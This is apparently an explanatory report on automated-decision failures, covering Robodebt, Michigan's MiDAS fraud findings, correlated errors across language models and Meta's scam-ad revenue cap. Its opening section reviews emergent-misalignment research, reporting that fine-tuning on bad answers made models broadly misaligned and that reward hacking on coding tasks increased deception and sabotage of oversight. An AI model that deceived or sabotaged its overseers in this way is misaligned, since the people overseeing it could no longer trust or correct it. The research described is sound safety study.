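In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They propose that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that bad examples strengthen the malicious ones. They found a pattern of internal activity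 that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text that matched these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

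Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They compared the original model's internal representation of each test question with that of the training data. The further a question was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Format also mattered, since rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

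The two explanations may be partly compatible. A persona could be one of the things that fine-tuning strengthens, and could become more active when a question resembles the training data. OpenAI's experiments have the advantage of intervening inside the model, while the similarity measure can predict which questions will be affected before fine-tuning.

Researchers also disagree about how easily the damage can be repaired. In the OpenAI experiments, 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a smaller model trained on risky financial advice recover after only 40 examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. They used a different model and different data, so this doesn't refute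 OpenAI's result, but it is a good reason to repeat OpenAI's test with answers of equal length.

Even the measured size of the effect depends on the test questions, the model that judges the answers and the score that counts as misaligned. So in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. They used thirteen harmful training sets, and for twelve they also trained a comparison model on good answers to the same prompts. The comparison models showed almost no misalignment, which supports the view that the effect is real. But models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, and Domingues and colleagues consider the cause an open question.

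These findings don't mean that a few wrong labels will turn an ordinary chatbot malicious, because the standard experiments use training sets full of deliberately bad answers. When the OpenAI researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the share that was incorrect. With data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks didn't cause broad misalignment, although it increased deception and sabotage of oversight. A company that fine-tunes a model for one job still has good reason to test it on others.

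### Which errors shrink

If random errors are independent and each has a typical size of σ, their average over n cases is typically about σ/√n. If the typical error is $15,000 per house, the average error over 10,000 randomly chosen houses is typically $150. But if the owners choose which offers to accept, the average overpayment remains $12,000 whether the company buys a hundred houses or ten thousand.

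Whether a feedback loop enlarges an error depends on how much of the error each round passes on to the next. Suppose 1% of a model's responses show some unwanted behaviour. After five rounds of training, that rate falls to 0.3% if each round multiplies it by 0.8, but rises to 7.6% if each round multiplies it by 1.5. In the policing table, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by only 10% per round, which someone comparing just two rounds could easily mistake for chance.

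Data that don't depend on the model's choices can interrupt this growth. Ensign and colleagues point out that an officer who chose a district at random each day would eventually learn both crime rates. A bank could offer its basic interest rate to a small random group of applicants, and a house buyer could pay for independent valuations of a random sample of houses, including those whose owners refused to sell. But the bank would lose money on some of the loans, and the police department would send some patrols where it expects less crime.

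## How scale, shared models and removed checks multiply errors

A fraud detector that classifies almost every case correctly can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an agency screens 10 million benefit claims, of which 0.5%, or 50,000, are fraudulent. Its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 1% of the honest ones (its false positive rate). That makes 45,000 fraudulent claims and 99,500 honest ones, so 69% of the flags are wrong. The harm depends mostly on what the agency does with a flag, particularly whether anyone checks it before the agency acts.

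### Why rare events produce false alarms

The detector in this example is correct about 99% of all claims. A program that flagged nobody would do slightly better, at 99.5%. Someone facing an accusation needs a different figure, the share of flags that are correct:

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of claims that are fraudulent (the base rate), s is the share of fraud that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. The table keeps the same detector and changes only the base rate.

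| Base rate | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450,000 | 95,000 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 45,000 | 99,500 | 69% |
| 0.05% | 4,500 | 99,950 | 96% |

Agencies tend to start with their most suspicious files, where the base rate is high. When they extend the search to ordinary files, the base rate falls, and a detector that did well in the pilot starts to flag mostly innocent people.

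Checking the flags by hand prevents many of these wrong accusations. If staff clear 90% of the honest claims and mistakenly clear 5% of the fraudulent ones, 9,950 honest and 42,750 fraudulent claims remain flagged, and the share of wrong accusations drops from 69% to 19%. But at half an hour per file, checking 144,500 files would keep about 40 people busy for a year, so an agency that automates to save money has a reason to cut this work.

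### Robodebt's averaging rule

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Its central step was a fixed rule, not a learned model, that divided an income figure by a number of fortnights, and a clerk could have made the same mistake by hand. The scheme is still a useful warning for anyone deploying machine learning, because most of the damage came from how widely the government applied the rule and how little anyone checked the results. The main account comes from a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post by barnoldlaw, reproduces its overview at length.

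Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported pay to the tax office, often only as a total for the year. National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the scheme compared the two:

1. The department took a person's employment income for the year from tax records.
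2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights in the year.
3. It compared each fortnight's average with what the person had reported.
4. It invited the person to explain any shortfall.
5. If the person could not do so, it demanded repayment.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits with no earnings. The rule spreads the year's A$26,000 in earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (invented figures), the rule produces a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, even though the person owes nothing.

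The tax record in this example is accurate. The rule also understates the person's income for the half of the year they worked, but that doesn't offset the false debt, because they received no benefits during that time.

Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, was in almost this position. She had worked full time for the first six months of the tax year and then received a student benefit. An analysis for the Royal Commission, summarised by Austaxpolicy, found that uneven income like hers was normal. Among recipients with any earnings, the share whose income was stable across the year ranged from less than 3% for youth payments to between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Of the others, more than 80% had periods when their income was more than A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

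### How the error reached so many people

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared tax and benefit records and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those that most strongly suggested an overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

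Robodebt moved most of this process online. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as it had previously reviewed in a year. It also went back over several earlier years. The Royal Commission thought staff had probably already recovered most of the money from those years by reviewing the largest discrepancies. The base rate of real, sizeable debts among the remaining files was therefore probably lower.

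The department also shifted the burden of proof. Officers had once investigated unexplained discrepancies, but now recipients who couldn't explain them were given a debt, often with a 10% penalty. People had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Letters went to old addresses, and staff deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would respond online. Confirming online that the annual total was correct could itself lead to a debt based on averaged income.

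In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. At that response rate, sending 20,000 letters a week would expose 12,000 people a week to averaging simply because they had not replied. According to the overview on barnoldlaw, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, which was 76% of those who had been through the online system.

Some staff saw the problem. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* include a whistleblower's claim that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. Senior decision-makers measured success by the number of completed reviews and the amount saved, so a wrong debt improved both figures, at least until somebody challenged it.

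The outside checks failed as well. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department's staff while they were preparing that proposal, and that a second had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. The Commission found that four others it investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

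Meanwhile, tribunal members were cancelling individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those people's cases but kept using the rule for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

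### What Robodebt cost

The scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 526,000 people, according to the Department of Social Services' transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme instead cost A$971 million to run, suspend and unwind, and saved A$406 million, for a net loss of about A$565 million.

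That estimate came before the 2025 settlement, in which the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, it also includes A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, and people had already received about A$112 million under an earlier settlement. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, about 125,000 people will share the new compensation, which works out to an average of A$3,800 each.

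SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The A$1.76 billion in debts plus both settlements and their costs comes to almost the same amount, so the total probably includes debts the government refunded or cancelled. Averaging alone gave the government no lawful basis to raise those debts.

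These sums leave out most of what recipients went through. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The US state of Michigan had a similar problem with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which issued findings of unemployment benefit fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, many without a human decision. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that officials had re-examined some of the cases and found 93% of the fraud findings wrong.

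A second figure came from the state auditor, who reported that 92% of appeals overturned the agency's finding of fraud, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal aren't a random sample, so this figure has the same weakness as the appeals figure for nH Predict.

Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the broadest count. The agency reviewed all 62,784 of the period's cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

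| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Overall, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't owed but had not intended to commit fraud, so MiDAS had in effect classified mistakes as fraud.

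In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them during the weeks of the claim. The error closely resembles Robodebt's. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes another cause, a data import fault that often left the $47 million system without the information it needed.

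As in Australia, money collected on wrong findings looked like income. The state fund that collected penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the budget. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people.

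### What human reviewers catch

Investigators in Michigan seem to have caught some of the program's mistakes, since the agency later reversed 44% of the findings they had handled, compared with 85% of the automatic ones. This comparison isn't controlled, and the cases that went to investigators may have been different from the start, perhaps because the evidence of fraud was stronger. Even so, 44% is a very high error rate for findings that an investigator had reviewed.

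Human checks have fallen short in other fields too. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study could see their patients' records, yet their decisions corrected only a small part of the tool's bias. A remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

Reviewers who accept a machine's output may lack the time, information or permission to disagree, so these cases don't establish that people simply defer to machines. If the whistleblower was right, Robodebt's compliance officers lacked permission, and naviHealth's staff risked discipline if patients' stays differed too much from the tool's projections. More sceptical reviewers would probably get much the same results.

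An agency can measure how much its reviewers contribute. It could give some of them the files without the system's recommendation and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it. It could also add files for which it already knows the right answer, or track how often reviewers approve the system's flags. In the fraud example, reviewers who work as well as the calculation assumed would approve about 64% of the flags. If they approved 95%, the agency should suspect that they weren't really checking.

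### One model, many employers

A job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another, whereas a benefit claimant has only one government to apply to. The applicant's protection weakens under algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model. Much of the theory comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan, who argued in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave employers worse off as a group, and from Bommasani and colleagues, who in 2022 studied how often the same person is turned down everywhere.

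Suppose 20 employers each interview the top quarter of the same 10,000 applicants. If their rankings were independent, each applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so about 32 people would get none. If all the employers used one model to rank applicants, the same 7,500 people would get no interview, however many employers there were.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They simulated markets in which each employer used a randomly chosen model. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants still got no interview.

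Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case employers would gain nothing by interviewing them. Interview outcomes also don't show how many people get jobs, because an employer whose favourite candidate goes elsewhere will usually hire someone else. Peng and Garg had predicted in 2024 that, once this is taken into account, monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because a similar number of people get jobs and the most popular candidates can choose among several offers.

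When Kim and colleagues added these effects, applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better if every employer used the same model. Employers did worse, because the candidates people judged best were less likely to be hired. Applying to more employers also helped less. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. Most of those extra applications don't help someone the model underrates.

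### Different models, similar mistakes

The résumé results reflect a wider pattern. Kim and colleagues also examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They compared each pair of models only on questions both got wrong, since any two good models will agree on most of the right answers.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
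|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

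Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two careful people might choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The newest models in their hiring simulation date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But the correlation rose with accuracy, so there is little reason to expect better models to solve the problem by themselves.

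Similar errors also make it less useful to have one model check another's work as a cheap substitute for human review. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. When both chose the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. If a bank's second model tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, its approval adds little. The bank could check for this by testing both models on cases that people have already decided carefully and counting how often both are wrong on the same case.

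### Errors that one change can fix

Replacing automated systems with people would not remove the errors. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had returned fraud decisions to trained staff, judges changed or reversed the unemployment agency's decision in 41% of all cases, which suggests that its staff also often judged poorly. That figure covers more than fraud, and some of the appeals may have concerned older, automated findings.

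Automated errors are consistent, so they can be corrected more quickly than scattered human errors. If 500 officers each misjudge people's income in their own way, finding one officer's mistake reveals little about the other 499. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging could not prove a debt, it could stop using the rule and refund everyone whose debt depended on it. Michigan could likewise identify the 40,195 cases that its program had decided alone.

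This advantage helps only if someone looks for a common cause and has the authority to act on it. In Australia, the tribunal had effectively identified the fault in individual cases, but the department treated each decision as a problem with one person's debt. Counting the reasons for successful appeals would have pointed to the rule as the common cause.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them. Robodebt's rule was so simple that publishing it might have been enough to expose the error, since anyone who had worked for only part of a year could have tested it on their own pay.

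## How companies can count harm in launch decisions

A company can use a guardrail metric to protect its revenue as well as its users. In the first half of 2025, Meta limited how much revenue its staff could give up by acting against suspected scammers. Reuters revealed the limit that November, in the first of several reports on internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces these reports.

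### Meta's cap on lost revenue

In late 2024 Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. It estimated that it was showing users 15 billion advertisements with clear signs of fraud every day, which earned it about $7 billion a year. Because Meta personalised advertisements, users who clicked on one scam were likely to see more.

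Meta's automated systems estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and the company banned only those who scored at least 95%. Likely scammers below that level had to pay more to win advertising auctions. If the scores were accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers who scored 90% were fraudsters, and all 100 could keep advertising. For a company that can only ban or do nothing, a 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning an honest business is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster alone (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). Charging higher prices was a middle option. Meta said that testing showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue, so the prices probably did some good, though Meta also earned more from each scam advertisement it still sold.

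According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million of the $90 billion it made over six months. This limit also included revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisements by mistake. High-risk scams were earning Meta about $3.5 billion every six months, so the team could have removed less than 4% of them if their ad slots had stayed empty. Other advertisers would have filled many of the slots, so the team could have removed more than that.

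Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said the 10% estimate was too high because it included many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027, but it worried about how a sudden drop would affect its business projections.

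Legal pressure on Meta has grown since then. In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue the company over scams (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The state wants Meta to hand over its profits from the advertisements. In December the European Commission said Meta had done too little to limit scam advertisements. *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (Markovic, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 6% of turnover. That would be about $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue, compared with the penalties of up to $1 billion anticipated in one internal document. The Commission's finding is preliminary and calls for better checks on advertisers' identities (Abdullahi, 2026, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*). Meta had already expanded those checks. One of its policy directors, quoted in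 Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026), said it had verified half its advertisers and was aiming for 90%.

### What a guardrail test has to establish

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) sets out different tests for guardrail metrics and success metrics, which a change is meant to improve. For a success metric, analysts start by assuming the change does nothing and look for evidence of a gain. For a guardrail metric, they start by assuming the change worsens the metric by the full amount allowed, and they approve the launch only if the data make that implausible.

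Suppose a company will accept a rise of at most 5% in scam complaints. Its A/B test estimates a rise of 2%, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 4% to a rise of 8%. An analyst who checks only for a statistically significant rise will find none and approve the launch. But the change fails the guardrail rule, because a rise of more than 5% is still plausible. The difference matters most in small tests, which rarely produce statistically significant results.

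Small permitted losses can also add up. If a company launches 20 changes and each worsens a guardrail metric by 0.5%, the total decline is about 10%, even though every launch stayed within a 1% margin. Companies can check for this with a holdout group, whose members receive none of the changes. Facebook keeps such a group, and *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) reports a nine-year experiment that used it to study how advertising affects users.

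### Rare harms need enormous tests

Suppose a change doubles the rate of some serious harm from 1 to 2 per 100,000 users. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the test (the group that gets one version) needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

users. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The answer is about 2.4 million users per arm.

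| Rate of harm, before and after | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 per 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 to 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 to 2 per 100,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1 to 1.1 per 100,000 | 165 million |

With 2.4 million users per arm, the company would expect about 24 cases in one arm and 48 in the other. With 100,000 per arm, it would expect one case in one arm and two in the other, a difference it couldn't distinguish from chance. Even if a group of 100,000 has no cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per 100,000.

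These calculations also assume that the company learns about every case. A platform usually doesn't find out when a user loses their savings after clicking on an advertisement. It can instead count a more common event that tends to come first, such as clicks on advertisements that staff later remove for fraud. A test needs only 2,300 users per arm to detect a doubling of these clicks from 1 to 2 per 100 users. But clicks are a proxy, so the company would have to check periodically that they still rise and fall with actual losses.

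### Users who learn to ignore advertisements

A short test can miss common harms too, if they take months to develop. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured one such effect in its search engine. People learn to ignore advertisements after seeing many poor ones, and become more willing to click after seeing good ones.

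To measure this learning, Google showed two groups different advertisements for several months, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in their clicks came from what they had learned. Running an ordinary A/B test for longer doesn't isolate the learning, because the different advertisements also affect clicks immediately, and seasons and other updates change the size of that immediate effect.

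This gave an answer only at the end, so Google added a second comparison. Each day it gave the new version, for that day only, to a fresh set of browsers that normally got the old one, and compared them with browsers that had been getting the new version all along. Both sets got the same version that day, so differences between them showed how much the long-term users had already changed.

An invented example shows why this can reverse a decision. Extra advertisements raise revenue by 10% immediately, but users gradually become 15% less likely to click. If half the remaining decline happens each month, revenue is still about 5% above the old level after two weeks, when many A/B tests end. After three months it is about 4% below the old level, and it eventually settles at 6.5% below.

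Google found strong effects of this kind on smartphones and cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked for Google, say this benefited both users and the business, though they give no revenue figures. Their studies typically lasted about three months, so they could have missed slower changes. But Google had a good commercial reason to get the answer right, and it acted on the result. LinkedIn's engineers ran similar experiments on the number of advertisements in its feed. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes revenue and engagement there as often in conflict.

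### Harm that moves outside the test

Hohnhold and colleagues point out that a test on users can't capture effects on advertisers or publishers, or how they respond. Those responses can make a safety measure look better than it is. Reuters reported that when governments such as Taiwan's required Meta to verify advertisers, scam advertisements there fell by as much as 29%. But Meta's system then showed the blocked advertisements more often in other countries. According to a March 2025 document, the harm would move there along with the revenue.

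Harm can also move from one group to the other within an A/B test. Suppose scammers defraud 100 people in each half of a platform's users. The company blocks some scams for one half, and the scammers' budgets go towards reaching the other half instead. The first half now has 70 victims and the second has 130. The test seems to show that blocking reduces fraud by 46%, although the total is still 200 victims.

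A company could avoid this by randomly choosing which advertisers to check, instead of which users to protect, and counting victims everywhere. To count victims who don't use the product, it needs outside data, such as surveys of the general public or bank records. A British regulator said Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, a figure that a test on Facebook users would not have produced.

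### A limit or a price

Once a company can estimate a harm, it can include it in a decision in two ways. It can set a limit h and choose the option that

maximises R subject to H ≤ h

where R is revenue and H is harm. Or it can put a price k on each unit of harm and maximise

R − kH

The price works like the weight on regret in the example of the two posts. Suppose a company is choosing among four settings for a fraud filter, and H is the number of people defrauded. The figures are invented.

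| Setting | R | H | R − kH if k = $100 | R − kH if k = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | $100m | 50,000 | $95m | $75m |
| Moderate | $99m | 20,000 | $97m | $89m |
| Strict | $95m | 10,000 | $94m | $90m |
| Strictest | $80m | 5,000 | $79.5m | $77.5m |

With a limit of 20,000 victims, the company picks the moderate setting. It makes the same choice if it assigns each victim a cost between about $33 and $400, but at $500 it picks the strict setting. A company that keeps the loosest setting is acting as if sparing one victim is worth less than about $33, because it could spare 30,000 people for $1 million.

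Meta reversed the first method by capping lost revenue instead of harm. In this example, a 0.15% cap would rule out even the moderate setting, which costs 1% of revenue and prevents 60% of the fraud. Such a cap applies regardless of how much harm each lost dollar prevents.

A limit is easier to explain and check than a price, and it suits harms that nobody wants to trade for revenue. But a company that is already below its limit gains nothing by improving further. A price keeps rewarding improvement, although somebody has to choose it. For fraud, the victims' average loss is a reasonable starting point. Other harms are more difficult to express in money, so Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, propose a "Human Impact Scorecard". It uses numbers and words to describe a system's effects on things such as bodily health and freedom of affiliation. Managers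 can then compare two systems without combining these effects into one total, but if each system is better in some respects, they still have to decide which respects matter more.

Both methods protect only what H includes. If a harm is missing from H, the theorem on missing attributes applies to it as before.

### Rolf and colleagues' YouTube study

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, applied a weighted objective to 39,817 videos that YouTube's algorithm had promoted. They gave each video a profit score p and a welfare score w, and selected it if

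(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on welfare. The profit score was the logarithm of the video's views divided by 100,000, so it was positive for videos with more views than that. The welfare score was 0.95 minus a model's estimate of the probability that the video promoted a debunked conspiracy theory.

Rolf and colleagues started from the selection that maximised engagement and could raise average quality by 1.1% for a 0.1% loss of engagement. Later gains required much larger losses. At α = 0.8, a further 0.3% of quality reduced engagement by 5.2%. The first improvements sacrifice little engagement because the company can begin by dropping videos that are probably conspiratorial and add little profit.

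These percentages are less impressive than they look. "Quality" here means only that a video is unlikely to promote a conspiracy theory, so a cruel or dangerous video could score well. The researchers checked the quality scores against 541 videos that people had labelled, but the model was trained on the same videos. The logarithm also understates the loss of popular videos, because one with 100 million views counts only three times as much as one with a million. A 0.1% loss in the engagement score could therefore be a much larger loss of views. No one tested the new selection on real viewers, who might have watched something else or left. The study gives good reason to look for changes near the point of maximum engagement that improve quality with little loss of engagement, but it doesn't establish how large the improvements would be on YouTube.

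Rolf and colleagues also tested how inaccurate a measure of welfare can be and still be useful. They used data on abalone, a shellfish, and treated harvesting older animals as more sustainable. Models trained on just 33 animals still produced a useful trade-off between profit and sustainability. Models trained on 16 predicted so poorly that giving any weight to sustainability made the harvest less sustainable. A company can therefore start with imperfect harm scores, but it should check them on new cases before relying on them.

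### Why metrics should sit near outcomes

Companies often count activity because it is quick and easy to measure, but activity can rise much faster than results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI coding tools with one who had been similarly active a year earlier.

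Developers with the full range of tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately but their total use did not. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release.

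The developers chose whether to use AI, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. It also leaves out much of the software that companies write for internal use, and new apps may need more time to find users. Still, a manager who judged the tools by lines of code would expect a far bigger benefit than one who counted releases.

Measures of safety work have the same problem. Stone said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025, but that number would also rise if scammers submitted more ads. User reports measure the harm more directly, and victims' losses do so more directly still. A count of rule violations can also miss scams that the rules don't cover. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules.

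Losses take longer to appear than removals and are harder to trace to a particular change. A company will probably need both measures, using removals to guide daily decisions and losses to check every few months whether removals are still a useful measure.

### Surveys and incident reports

Surveys can reveal harm that doesn't affect how often people use a product. *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to an internal memo, Meta's users distrusted the company but kept logging in. Surveys can also measure uncommon harms. If 1% of users have lost money to a scam in the past year, a random survey of 10,000 would estimate that share to within about 0.2 percentage points. The real error would be larger, because some victims are too embarrassed to report the loss and others have stopped using the product.

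For the rarest harms, investigating individual cases is more practical than waiting for a statistical result, but it requires the company to read the reports it receives. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. It hoped to reduce that share to no more than 75%. In one later case, a hacker took over a Canadian air force recruiter's account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account. A former colleague who trusted her lost C$40,000, and at least four other people were defrauded before Meta took the account down.

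A company that can't investigate every report could still have people recheck a random 400 each week to estimate the share of wrong decisions to within about five percentage points. For serious cases, staff should also find out what caused the harm, who else it affected and what test would have caught it. Then they can add that test to the launch process.

Public incident databases are less useful for early warning. For example, the OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), but it dates from the day Reuters first reported on the problem.

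### Staged release and the power to stop a launch

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a product has 300 million users and a change causes one extra case of serious harm per 100,000 users. A full launch would harm 3,000 more people. A first stage of 1%, or 3 million users, would harm about 30 more, and could detect a doubling from 1 to 2 cases per 100,000 if the comparison group were equally large. Each stage has to last long enough for harm to appear and for people to report it. A company with 200,000 users has too few for this test, so it has to rely more on testing dangerous situations before launch and on investigating incidents.

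These measures help only if somebody can stop the launch. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts because the A/B test looked good. At Meta, staff found in May 2025 that 800 accounts advertising from China had generated $28 million in rule-breaking advertisements in a month. One employee asked whether the company would punish the advertising agencies behind them, and another replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million, but first wanted to check that colleagues working on growth wouldn't object. Meta told Reuters that the figures weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

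An earlier team had achieved more. In the second half of 2024, it helped reduce the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. According to one document, the team's work stopped after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts. The timing suggests that the team's work was effective, though other things may have changed at the same time.

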